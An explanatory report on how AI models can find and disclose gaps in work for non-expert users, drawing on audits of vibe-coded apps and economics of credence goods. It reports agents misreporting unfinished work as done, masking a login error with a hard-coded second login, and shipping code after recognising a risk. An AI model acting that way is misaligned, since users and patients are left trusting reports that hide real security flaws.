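# How AI Models Should Tell Non-Experts What Their Work Still Lacks

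## What a non-expert cannot see in finished-looking work

AI models now write software, reports, contracts and data analyses for people who describe what they want in ordinary language. Many of these people are non-expert users, who have never done the kind of work they ask for. They can see whether the work appears to function, but they cannot judge its hidden qualities, such as whether an app keeps its data private or whether a report's sources support its claims. A gap is something the work needs for its intended use but lacks, such as an access check, a backup or a verified citation. A human professional who hands over a half-finished job would normally tell the client what is missing. Researchers in computer security, human-computer interaction, economics and AI evaluation have each examined how a model should do the same for a client who cannot check the work.

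Much of the evidence comes from software because of vibe coding, which means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code with little or no review. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced the term in February 2025. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that people now use it for most programming by conversation, including work by professionals who inspect the code. Lovable, a company whose tool builds whole apps from a chat, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) collected 9,041 open-source apps that AI had written almost entirely. The median app had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files and took about eight days from first to last change. About one in nine was live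 on the public internet.

### A booking app that passes its owner's test

Suppose a physiotherapist who can't program asks a model for an app where patients can create an account, book appointments and read their treatment notes. The model sends back a link. The physiotherapist logs in as a test patient, books Tuesday at ten, sees the slot turn grey and opens the notes page. All of this works, but the app still has three serious gaps.

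Any patient who logs in to the app can read other patients' records. The app checks that a visitor has logged in, but not that the requested record belongs to them. Each record has a number in its web address, so a patient who changes 41 to 42 sees someone else's notes. The owner has one test account and no reason to try changing the number.

A booking app that looks finished can still let two patients book the same slot. When a patient presses the button, the app checks whether the slot is free and then saves the booking. If two patients press it at nearly the same moment, the app can find the slot free for both before it saves either booking. One person testing the app alone will never trigger this flaw, which programmers call a race condition. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) lists race conditions among the flaws that developers may let through when they judge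 code by its observed outcome.

Nothing is backed up, either. An app with a second copy of its database looks the same as one without until somebody deletes the wrong table or the hosting account lapses.

A successful demo is weak evidence against gaps like these. An observation favours one possibility over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first, and an app with no access check is just as likely to pass the owner's trial as an app with one. If half of all such apps lack the check, then half of those that pass the trial lack it too. The trial does rule out some faults, such as a dead button or a page that fails to load, but a layperson would have found those anyway.

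More rounds of trying and fixing may not help, and they can do harm. Deng and colleagues describe apps whose code relied on technical facts that the model had made up. Many such mistakes break something visible, so somebody corrects them. The mistakes that remain cause no visible error. In one app, the code called an encryption function that does not exist, the error handling hid the failure, and the app went on storing secrets without effective encryption. In other apps, fixing a visible error created a security hole. One agent got around a login error by adding a second way to log in, with a username and password written into the code, so to the owner the login problem looked solved.

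Something close to the physiotherapist's case has already happened. In *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story*, the Swiss developer Brunner (2026) describes a medical appointment at which a staff member said they had watched a video about building software with AI and then built a patient management system. According to widal's *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering*, the practice had imported all its patient data and put the app on the open internet. The database had no access control, and after thirty minutes of exploring the app, Brunner could read and change every patient's record.

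Whether a missing feature counts as a gap depends on the intended use. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) describes publicly reachable apps that the security firm Red Access found, including a hospital's app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Some of the tools used to build such apps made them public by default. The head of Replit, which sells one of these tools, replied that public apps are supposed to be reachable and that a single click makes them private. That reply is fair for an app that shows a restaurant menu, but for a hospital's app it assumes that the owner knows there is a choice to make. Red Access's chief executive doubted that ordinary users would "think about role-based access", meaning rules about which kinds of user may see what.

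Professional developers expect a prototype to be incomplete in these ways and have a separate stage, called production hardening, for making it safe and dependable for real users and real data. Even they can misjudge how much of that work remains. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) report that the AI's polished suggestions made a production-ready application seem within reach, while the requirements it drew up tended to leave out security, performance and reliability. Their evidence for this is experience from their own projects, though they also ran a security scanner on seven early vibe-coded products, and it flagged 970 issues. These researchers and practitioners use such tools often, whereas the physiotherapist has no earlier project to compare with.

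### Documents and analyses

Non-experts can test even less in a written document than in software, which they can at least try out. Suppose a landlord asks for a tenancy agreement and the model writes one, with numbered clauses on rent, deposit, repairs and notice, without first asking which country the flat is in, as a lawyer would. The rules on deposits and notice differ between countries, so an agreement that is sound in one may be partly void in another, and the landlord can't tell from the wording whether this one is valid where the flat is.

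*Beyond fabrication* (2026) observes that readers of reports by AI research agents also cannot inspect how each number was produced. A number may appear in the underlying data and still be attached to the wrong thing. The paper also warns that readers who reject every unchecked number will discard a good deal of sound work, because most of the numbers that a cautious automatic checker failed to verify did trace back to a source.

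Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched people run into a hidden flaw of this kind. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company the same AI tool and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, and the written brief said so. By default, the AI makes up the missing column from the same workplace measures it then uses to predict it. The model therefore recovers the AI's own formula, and its accuracy of around 90% or more does not measure how well it predicts who will leave. Of the 15 submissions that contained a trained model, 11 had a flaw of this type. Two experts noticed the circularity in their own models, but no novice did. Two designers submitted work that covered everything the brief asked for, but afterwards they could neither explain how their model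 worked nor tell the researchers that the data did not show who had left.

Participants who had said beforehand that they were comfortable delegating such work to AI ended up more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but graders scored their work no higher. The sample is small, from one company and one task, and Ma and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses. Experts who don't examine the work are in the same position as non-experts. Three of the eight experts, who had left nearly everything to the AI, scored zero on understanding, and one of them ran out of time before reading the final output.

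### What the owner has to go on

In most of these cases the model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a file editor or a command line. The transcript records everything the agent did, including tool calls and their results. The work report, usually a few paragraphs at the end, is the agent's own account of what it did, what it checked and what it delivered.

AI agents sometimes report unfinished work as finished. In its guidance for engineers who test agents, the AI company Anthropic gives the example of an agent that writes "Your flight has been booked", when what matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place.

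The physiotherapist could open the transcript, but would find a long run of commands and file names. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of code, can also be a poor fit for non-technical users and often leave the checking to them. According to *AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026), checking each version often relies on the agent's own reports and whatever the owner can find by hand. Since checking by hand won't tell the owner about the access check, the race condition or the missing backup, the work report has to include them.

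A model tells the user what its work lacks through caveats, which are statements that the work has a gap or that a claim about it is uncertain. Examples are "I have not set up backups" and "I could not confirm that this clause is valid in your country". When the model states how sure it is, the user needs that confidence to be calibrated, meaning it matches how often such statements turn out true. For example, if a model says it is 90% sure that each of many booking apps keeps its records private, about nine in ten of them should do so.

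### Services a buyer cannot judge

Economists have studied a very similar problem for half a century. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the idea of credence goods, which are goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after purchase. It extended an older distinction between search goods, such as a shirt, which a buyer can assess before paying, and experience goods, such as a restaurant meal, which a buyer can assess by consuming them. Car repairs and medical treatments are credence goods because the buyer may never find out whether they were the right ones.

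According to Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, the problem arises when the seller knows more than the customer about what the customer needs, and it is cheaper for the same party to make the diagnosis and do the work. Both conditions hold for the booking app, where the model decides what such an app requires, builds it, and then reports on its own work. Before AI wrote any software, *The Economics of Credence Goods* had already named the provision of software programs as a prime example of a credence good, along with repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in a strange city.

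The comparison fits less well when it comes to what goes wrong. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) distinguish undertreatment, where the client needs an elaborate service and gets a simple one; overtreatment, where the client gets more than the problem required; and overcharging, where the client pays for work that nobody did. Darby and Karni worried mainly about sellers who prescribe too much. Chiu and Karni write that the customer can typically tell afterwards whether a repair was sufficient, because the car runs, but not whether it was necessary. The physiotherapist has the opposite problem, undertreatment that stays hidden after the work is delivered, because the app can run even if the work was insufficient.

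The dishonest mechanic in economic models also differs in motive, because he knows the right repair and profits from selling another. An AI model that leaves out an access check may not have noticed that the app needs one, and no incentive can make an expert disclose what it hasn't noticed. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental paper in which language models act as expert advisers, treats the objective people give an AI as a new tool for regulators and service providers. That tool affects honesty much more than it affects accidental omissions.

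The remedies from this literature partly carry over. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, markets can keep experts honest if, among other conditions, either the customer can verify what work the expert did or the law makes the expert liable for doing too little. Liability works only if somebody notices the failure, and a patient who reads a neighbour's notes may never mention it. Verification looks more promising. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk of the car. The booking app's owner can make a similar check by using a second test account to try to open the first patient's notes, provided that somebody tells the owner to do so.

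### Three ways a gap stays hidden

Sometimes the model does not notice the gap. It builds the notes page without considering that one patient might ask for another's record. Deng and colleagues audited 200 live apps, nine in ten of which had at least one security flaw, and traced 658 of the 1,186 flaws to rules that safe software requires but that users had not spelled out. They inferred from the code, its history and its comments that the model had not noticed these gaps. The model did not necessarily lack the knowledge to prevent them. When the researchers had an agent redo 22 of these tasks, three times each, the flaw came back in 16 of 66 runs after a short lay request, but in only 4 of 66 when the request added that the code should be ready for production.

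At other times the model notices a flaw and does not tell the user. It records in the transcript that any logged-in user can query the notes table, then writes in its work report that the app is ready for patients. Deng and colleagues read the records of the 434 runs, out of 1,680, in which the agent had reintroduced the flaw under study. In 90 of them, the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. This is good evidence that an agent can notice a risk without fixing it. It is weaker evidence that agents hide such risks from users, because in many of these runs the agent left a warning, comment or recommendation in place of the fix, and the figure of 90 combines those runs with the ones in which the user was told nothing.

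A warning can also come in a form that the user cannot use. The login code of one audited app contained a note that password checking was still to be added and that the app would let people in without it for now, and the app went live in that state. Another app exported its database to backup files, with the unstated assumption that the owner would keep them out of the public code repository. The owner didn't know to do this and published the files, which contained names and email addresses.

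A non-expert may not understand a caveat even when it sits at the top of the work report. "Row-level security is not enabled on the notes table" is accurate, and a programmer would know what to do about it. The physiotherapist needs to read that any patient who logs in can see every other patient's notes, and that no real patient should get the link until someone has fixed this.

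## Finding what the work still lacks

A model can only tell the physiotherapist about gaps it has found, and rereading finished work is a poor way to find them. A reviewer can spot a wrong line of code by reading it, but has to think of an access check before noticing that the code lacks one.

Some AI tools draft doctors' notes from recorded consultations, and a second model often checks the drafts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such a checker notices missing facts. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one copy containing a single known error. Eight versions of the checker scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%. Telling a checker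 to look for missing information hardly helped. A checker that gave a yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness rejected 40% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the complete ones.

The model did better when its task was to list the facts that the consultation had established, then decide whether the note contained each one. One version still caught only 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. About a third of the improvement came from having a list, and the rest from having to judge each item. The eight simpler checkers had no room for extended reasoning, which may explain some of the difference.

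This weakness also appears outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and a shortened copy and asked what was missing. Models of that time did poorly, although simple rules of thumb can solve the task. Finding what an app lacks is harder still, because the model has no original to compare it with and has to work out what should be there from what the app is for.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) sets out a limit that applies even to a good list. A reviewer, human or machine, can only question items it can name. It may notice particular gaps, but it can't certify that nothing is missing without a separate guarantee that its list is complete. A model that has checked an app against twelve requirements can report on those twelve, but it has no basis for telling the owner that the app has no other gaps.

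### Working from the intended use

For the booking app, the model starts with what the owner asked for. Strangers will reach the app over the internet, it will hold health records, several people will use it at once, and the practice will rely on it for its appointment schedule. Each of these facts creates requirements. It helps to list them before opening the code, because a list drawn up from the code can easily contain only what the code already has.

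The model then goes through each page of the app, each request the server answers, each database table, each file that goes online and each outside service. For every part, it decides which requirements apply and marks them as met, unmet or unknown. It needs evidence to mark a requirement as met, ideally from a test that would have failed if the requirement weren't met. The table gives one example for each of six areas.

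| Area | What the practice needs | A check that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Patients can open only their own notes | Log in as one patient and request another patient's record by its number |
| Edge cases | Each slot goes to one patient | Send two bookings for the same slot at the same moment |
| Data loss | The records survive a deleted table | Restore the latest backup into an empty database |
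| Monitoring | Somebody learns that the app is down before patients do | Stop a test copy of the app and see whether an alert arrives |
| Accessibility | Patients who use a keyboard or screen reader can book | Complete a booking without a mouse |
| Legal duties | The practice can meet its duties on health records | For each duty, find the feature that serves it, such as exporting a patient's data |

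A feature can work in the owner's trial and still be inaccessible to some users. In the trial, the booked slot turned grey. A patient who is blind, or who can't distinguish that grey from the colour of a free slot, couldn't tell from this that the slot was taken. *EduPluginBench* (2026), a test of AI-written teaching software, treats accessibility defects as relevant to whether software is fit for release. Its automatic checks cover whether controls have names that a screen reader can announce, whether a keyboard can operate them, and whether any status is shown by colour alone.

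Such defects are common in work that otherwise functions. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) built ten large projects with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The projects scored 91% on average for working as described. One automatic scanner flagged 1,305 design problems in them, and another flagged 3,193. Poor error handling and accessibility were among the most frequent types.

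An app can run on its developer's machine without monitoring, so the lack of it tends to show only after launch. *ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif and colleagues, 2026) lists 50 rules for production hardening, such as keeping passwords out of the code, recording errors, and providing an address that a monitoring service can call to check whether the app is up. The researchers checked 499 public projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found that the average project broke 14.8 rules and every project broke at least one they rate as critical. They chose projects by licence and technology, not by who wrote them, so the figures don't isolate AI-written code.

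Fixed rules like these suit requirements that nearly all live apps share, but they can't cover those that depend on the owner's situation, as most legal duties do. EU law, for example, gives health data extra protection and lets patients ask for a copy of the data a practice holds on them. The model can list the duties that probably apply and check whether the app has a feature for each, but someone qualified should judge whether the result satisfies the law.

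The list also needs to cover what should be absent from the work. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding agent, because a packaging rule failed to exclude a debugging file. Xie (2026) points out in *VibeGuard* that no line of the program itself was wrong. Users ask for things to include, but nobody asks the agent to keep a debugging file out of the published version. For the booking app, the model should check that the live version contains no test patients, debugging pages or password files.

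Some gaps are outside the code. In Khalid and colleagues' tests, agents removed leaked credentials from the history of several projects, and the automatic check passed each time. But nobody had replaced the credentials at the services that issued them, so anyone who had copied one could still have used it.

### What an audit of 200 live apps found

Deng and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on which security gaps to expect. They counted an app as vibe-coded if AI had written its first saved version and at least 90% of its changes and lines of code. They drew 200 at random from the 984 such web apps that were live. Two AI agents, each working with two different sets of security instructions, examined the code of every app in the sample and produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then looked for a way to exploit each candidate and tried harmless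 probes on the live sites, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed these and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable.

Of the 200 apps, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and those apps had a median of six. The researchers rated 65.77% of the vulnerabilities Critical or High, the top two of four levels. The most common type was broken access control, which lets people see or change things they shouldn't, as when one patient reads another's notes. It affected 64% of the apps. More than half let untrusted input reach places where it could do harm, and about as many had faults in how they verified users' identities. Even apps with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged about two vulnerabilities each, and those with more than 20,000 averaged twelve.

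About 77% of the access-control flaws were in code that runs on the server, which an owner never sees while clicking through the pages. A model that checks its work by opening the pages and trying the buttons is likely to miss them for the same reason.

Weak access control had already caused a well-known failure in apps built with Lovable. These apps send requests from the visitor's browser straight to the database, so rules in the database, called row-level security, have to control which rows each visitor may read or change. Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) describes the discovery in March 2025 that many Lovable apps lacked secure rules. CVE-2025-48757 is the flaw's number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Lovable Vulnerability Explained*, by the software vendor Superblocks, reports that Palmer's scan found 303 exposed points of access across 170 projects.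 The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE's entry, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

The US government's NVD entry, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, marks the flaw as disputed because Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. Deng and colleagues call arrangements like this a mismatch between responsibility and capability, since the agent does most of the design and the user may be unable to judge it.

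Checking that an app has row-level security is not enough. Palmer (2025) explains in the technical note *CVE-2025-48757* that the rules may exist and still not match the app's business logic, meaning what each kind of user should be able to do. A rule that lets every logged-in patient read the notes table would pass a check that only looks for a rule. The model finds the gap by comparing the rule with the app's intended use.

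The audit has several limitations. It covers only security, so an app with no backups and no accessible booking page could pass. It includes only open-source web apps that carried traces of Claude Code or Lovable. AI agents did most of the searching, including Claude Code, which had built many of the apps. Deng and colleagues did test for missed flaws. Two outside researchers reviewed 20 apps without seeing the results and found nothing the audit had missed, and the same method found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice app.

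Private apps could be better or worse, but other reports give no reason to think the problem is limited to open-source code. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites an October 2025 scan in which the firm Escape.tech found 2,038 high-impact vulnerabilities across roughly 1,400 vibe-coded apps. It also describes a founder with no technical background who advertised in March 2025 that AI had written all the code for his paid service. Within two days, outsiders were exploiting the service's exposed access keys and bypassing its paywall, and he shut it down.

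### How the gaps got in

Deng and colleagues read the code, comments and change history for each vulnerability and sorted the causes into eight failure modes. More than half of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) came from unstated requirements, which they call hidden security rules, such as scrambling passwords before storing them or checking permissions on the server. One app inserted an outside service's reply into a web page without neutralising any code in it, so an attacker could run a script in a visitor's browser.

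Laypeople's requests leave out many such rules. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three AI platforms wrote automation scripts from realistic non-expert requests, and every script had vulnerabilities. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compared models' code with human answers to common programming tasks and found the models better at neutralising user input before displaying it and at keeping secret keys out of the code. But when the task was to fetch a web address supplied by a user, the models' code often fetched it without checking where it led. Models follow some unstated rules and miss others, which is a reason to check each rule separately.

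Three other failure modes came from choices made during the work:

- Demo-oriented design accounted for 174 vulnerabilities (14.7%). One app kept users' access tokens in the browser, "encrypted" with an encoding that anybody can reverse, and a comment explained that this was for a demo.
- Incomplete change propagation accounted for 110 (9.3%). An agent added a key check to a new group of requests and left eleven older ones open. Searching this app for a key check would have found one, so the model has to go through every request.
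- Function-fix side effects accounted for 100 (8.4%). Here the agent removed a visible error by weakening a protection, as with the hard-coded second login.

Forgotten obligations were fewer, at 50 (4.2%), but 90% were Critical or High, compared with 58% of the hidden-rule flaws. Programmers mark unfinished work with comments that begin with words like TODO or FIXME. The login that let people in without checking a password had such a comment, which would remind a programmer to finish it, but the physiotherapist will never open the file. These gaps should be among the easiest for a model to find, because it can search for "TODO", "for now" and "demo" and decide whether the live app needs each unfinished piece.

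Another 72 vulnerabilities (6.1%) arose because the agent left a step to the user without saying so, such as keeping a secret file out of the public code, changing a default password or updating a component with a known flaw. Experienced developers do these things routinely, unlike the owner who published the backup files. To find such gaps, a model can go through everything it has built and list what somebody must still do before and after launch. It can then check whether the owner knows about each task and can do it.

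The two remaining modes were rare. Invented technical facts caused 13 vulnerabilities (1.1%), including the call to a non-existent encryption function. Insecure instructions caused nine (0.8%), though the true number may be higher because the researchers could only count instructions that survived in a project's files. In one project, the agent followed written guidance to protect a secret key by shifting its characters one or two places along.

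### Running the same tasks again

Deng and colleagues then tested what makes an agent avoid these flaws. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, covering every failure mode except invented facts, which are hard to reproduce. For each one, they restored the project to its state before the flaw and had an agent do the same task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. In the baseline condition, a mid-strength model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family received a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. Each of the other conditions changed one thing.

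| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned | Same, for hidden security rules only |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Request adds "ready for production" | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Agent has security-hardening instructions | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Request adds "write well-structured code" | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| Request adds "review your changes" | 23.8% | 24.2% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% | 40.9% |
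| Detailed technical instructions | 45.7% | 36.4% |

Asking the agent to review its changes made no difference to how often it broke hidden security rules. This fits what Fox and colleagues found in medical notes, where a checker asked an open question about missing content had nothing definite to look for. The hardening instructions, which supply reusable security checks, cut the rate of violations by more than half. The agent can learn what the code is for from the phrase "ready for production," even though the phrase names no particular flaw.

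Detailed technical instructions made the apps much less secure. Deng and colleagues concluded from the records of the runs that the agent followed the specification more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. A non-expert who copies technical instructions may therefore get a less safe app than one who asks plainly. A model shouldn't take a detailed specification as a sign that its author has thought about security.

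In 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition, three identical attempts at a task did not all give the same result. So a model can't infer that this booking app has an access check just because the apps it builds usually do.

In 20.7% of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent had recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway. Deng and colleagues recommend blocking the agent from finishing while a risk is unresolved. The agent has to remember the risk whether it decides to fix it or disclose it. If it adds each risk to a list as soon as it notices it, it doesn't have to rediscover the risk when it writes the work report.

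The replay is better evidence about how the conditions compare than about how often agents write unsafe code. The researchers picked tasks in which an agent had already made the mistake, so 25.7% is not the rate for ordinary requests. They also counted only whether the original flaw, or one like it, came back, and a run that avoided it may have introduced a different flaw. This matters because Jha and colleagues cite evidence that asking for secure code changes which kinds of weakness appear without reliably reducing their number.

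*SecureForge* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on the request alone. Its prompts asked leading models for secure, production-quality code and named the types of weakness it would test for. An automatic scanner still found weaknesses in 23% of the outputs, and 12.7% of the outputs had a weakness but passed their functional tests. The model therefore needs to check the finished code against that list. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), models can identify vulnerabilities in code they have written, but they don't do this check before handing it over.

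### Flaws in code that the user brings

Sometimes the gap is in work the model didn't do. The physiotherapist might paste in code from a relative or another AI tool and ask why the calendar shows the wrong day. If the code also exposes patients' notes, the model should tell the physiotherapist.

In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether models volunteer such warnings. They took 300 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. Each contained vulnerable code but asked about something else. In one, a developer wanted to know why stray characters appeared at the end of some web addresses. The code also switched off the check that a website is genuine, which would let an attacker intercept the traffic. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all explained the stray characters, but none mentioned the disabled check.

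For half of the questions, someone on Stack Overflow had already pointed out the danger. On those, GPT-4 warned the user in 40% of cases, Llama 3 in 28% and Claude 3 in 22%. The rates fell to between 12% and 17% on the other half, where nobody had pointed out the danger and the researchers had disguised the code so that the models would be less likely to recognise it from training. The models did best with familiar problems such as passwords written into the code, which they mentioned about 30% of the time. When they warned the user, they usually explained more about the cause, the possible attack and the remedy than the people on Stack Overflow had.

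Those models are now outdated, and the closest later measurement covers code that the models wrote themselves. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the summer of 2025. More than half of the programs were vulnerable. GPT-4o gave a security warning with 22.0% of its vulnerable programs, and Gemini with 13.9%. Neither model is current, so it is still unknown how often today's models warn people about flaws in code they bring.

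Chen and colleagues also varied how the models learned that a user preferred an insecure method. When the preference was stored in long-term memory from an earlier conversation, warnings stayed rare, at 27.6% of vulnerable programs for GPT-4o and 15.2% for Gemini. When the user stated the preference in the request itself, the rates rose to 67.4% and 57.5%. The models could evidently recognise many of these dangers but were much more likely to mention one when the user had just named the risky method. A non-expert with a calendar problem won't name the method, so the model has to supply the list of things to check.

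## Deciding what to fix, ask about or disclose

Once the model has a list of gaps, it has to decide whether to fix each one, ask the user about it, disclose it, hold back a risky step until somebody resolves it, or leave it out of the work report.

It is usually best for the model to fix a gap when the repair is quick, the model can test it, and the owner would have no reason to object. The booking app's missing access check is such a gap. A few lines of server code can compare the logged-in patient with the patient named on the record, and the model can use a second test account to check that they work.

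Some repairs depend on things that only the user knows. The model can't tell from the code whether the receptionist should be able to read treatment notes, or how much the practice would pay each month for backups. OpenAI (2025) publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, it told them to make a safe guess where they can, state their assumptions and ask clarifying questions where appropriate, but to avoid trivial ones. So a model can choose the colour of a button without asking, but it should ask the landlord which country the flat is in, because a wrong guess could void part of the agreement.

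A model should disclose gaps that it can't close or doesn't have permission to close. For example, only someone with access to the practice's accounts can replace a leaked password at the service that issued it. The 2025 Spec required models to get approval before going beyond the agreed task, even when a further step seemed to be in the user's interest. Under that rule, if the physiotherapist pastes in code and asks only about the calendar, the model would fix the calendar, explain that the code also exposes patients' notes, and offer to fix that too.

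The model should reserve blocking for steps that can't be undone. For example, if a stranger copies a patient's notes from an app, taking the app offline doesn't undo the harm. The model can refuse to publish the app with real records in it while it continues building and testing.

### When a fix is cheap

The physiotherapist can't write an access check, even if the model clearly explains that the app needs one. They could ask the model to add it, but that takes another round of conversation for work the model could have done at once. They could also pay a developer or launch the app without the check. If the model fixes the problem itself, patients are protected even if the owner never opens the work report. Some of the agents in Deng and colleagues' replay recognised a risk but shipped the code with only a comment about it, which is little better than saying nothing to an owner who doesn't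 read code.

An untested fix can be worse than a caveat, though, because the owner will believe the problem is gone. The model should treat the problem as unfixed until it has confirmed that the second test account can't open the first patient's notes.

### A rule for what to disclose

For the gaps that remain, the model can weigh what a caveat would achieve against what it costs the reader. Let *p* be the chance that the gap causes harm and *L* the loss if it does, including losses to patients and other people who never see the work report. Without a caveat, the expected harm is *p* × *L*. Let *a* be the share of that harm that the caveat would avert, and *c* the cost of the attention it takes up. The model should disclose the gap when

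*a* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

The numbers in this paragraph are illustrative. Suppose the exposed patient records have a one-in-ten chance of causing harm, the loss would be £50,000, and a clear caveat would avert half of it. The caveat is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 × £50,000 = £2,500, and reading it takes attention worth perhaps £5 to the owner, so the model should disclose the gap. A cosmetic flaw, such as a slightly misaligned button, has a 90% chance of annoying somebody, but the loss would be only £2 and a caveat would avert 30% of it. That caveat is worth 0.3 × 0.9 × £2 = £0.54, which is less than the attention it takes, so the model should leave it out.

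A model will rarely have precise values for *p* or *L*, but often it doesn't need them. With the other figures unchanged, the caveat about patient records is worth giving as long as the chance of harm is above 1 in 5,000, so the estimate of one in ten could be almost 500 times too high without changing the decision.

The value of *a* depends on the reader as much as on the gap. If nine in ten owners read the caveat, eight in ten of those understand it, and seven in ten of those act on it successfully, *a* is about 0.5. If the model writes the same caveat in database jargon and only one reader in ten understands it, *a* falls to 0.06. The caveat is then worth about £315, which still passes the test but is far less than the clearer version is worth.

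Attention costs also add up. Thirty separate caveats about cosmetic flaws would cost £150 of the owner's attention for about £16 of benefit, and people grow used to warnings that rarely matter. One line saying that about thirty small visual flaws remain, and offering to list them, might cost £5. It could be worth including if it prompted the owner to act as often as the separate caveats would.

The model can use the same figures to choose between disclosing a gap, fixing it and holding back the launch. The patient-records gap carries £5,000 of expected harm, and a caveat that averts half of it leaves £2,500. If the model can write and test the access check for a few pounds of computing, it should do that. If it can't, and a day's delay would cost the practice £200, it should hold back the launch. If the chance of harm were only one in a thousand, £25 of expected harm would remain after the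 caveat, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the model should disclose the gap and go ahead.

The rule covers only what the model volunteers. If an owner asks whether the app has backups, the model should answer truthfully, however much of the owner's attention the answer takes. Expected values can also make a rare disaster look acceptable even though it would close the practice, and a legal duty still applies when the likely fine is small.

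### From a laptop to a public launch

Whether a gap deserves a caveat can change even if the code stays the same. The table shows this for the missing access check as more people use the app, again with illustrative numbers.

| Where the app is | *a* | *p* | *L* | Value of the caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the owner's laptop, with invented patients | 0.5 | 0.01 | £20 | £0.10 |
| With five colleagues, who enter their own details | 0.5 | 0.05 | £1,000 | £25 |
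| On the public internet, with patients' records | 0.5 | 0.1 | £50,000 | £2,500 |

In the first row, the caveat fails the test only if the app stays on the laptop. The owner may well publish it, as the practice that Brunner visited did. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the owner will do so without consulting the model again. The owner would have to remember an early caveat for weeks, so it might avert only a tenth of the harm, but it would still be worth about £167. The model should therefore mention once, in a sentence, that the prototype is not ready for real patients.

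It should then repeat the caveat when the owner asks to launch, because the owner is then making the decision the caveat is about and can act on it straight away. If repeating it raises *a* from 0.1 to 0.5, that averts another £2,000 of expected harm.

The model has to notice when an app is about to launch. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model rarely knows how people will use its work later or what safeguards exist outside it. Some requests suggest a launch is near, such as asking for a public link, importing a patient list or connecting a payment service. When the signs are unclear, the model can ask whether real patients will use the app. The question takes little effort to answer, and the answer can raise the value of a caveat from pennies to thousands of pounds.

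In a long project, the model may also no longer be able to see its own warning. OpenAI's 2025 Spec explains that ChatGPT shortens conversations that are too long for the model to process, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Keeping the list of gaps in a project file avoids this problem. The list should include the gaps that the model decided not to mention, because those decisions can also change at launch.

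### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI published its newest Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists one aim as having models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A missing access check is one such situation when nobody asked for the check.

Under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are unsure of. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists this under honesty and transparency, one of the five values that now organise the spec. Another value, care, includes doing work that people can rely on. OpenAI had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

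*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Model Spec has a new section on human oversight, under which models should make errors and risks visible, remain correctable, and not evade monitoring or shutdown. The section is mainly about people keeping control of AI, so it is a less direct guide to whether a model should mention a missing backup.

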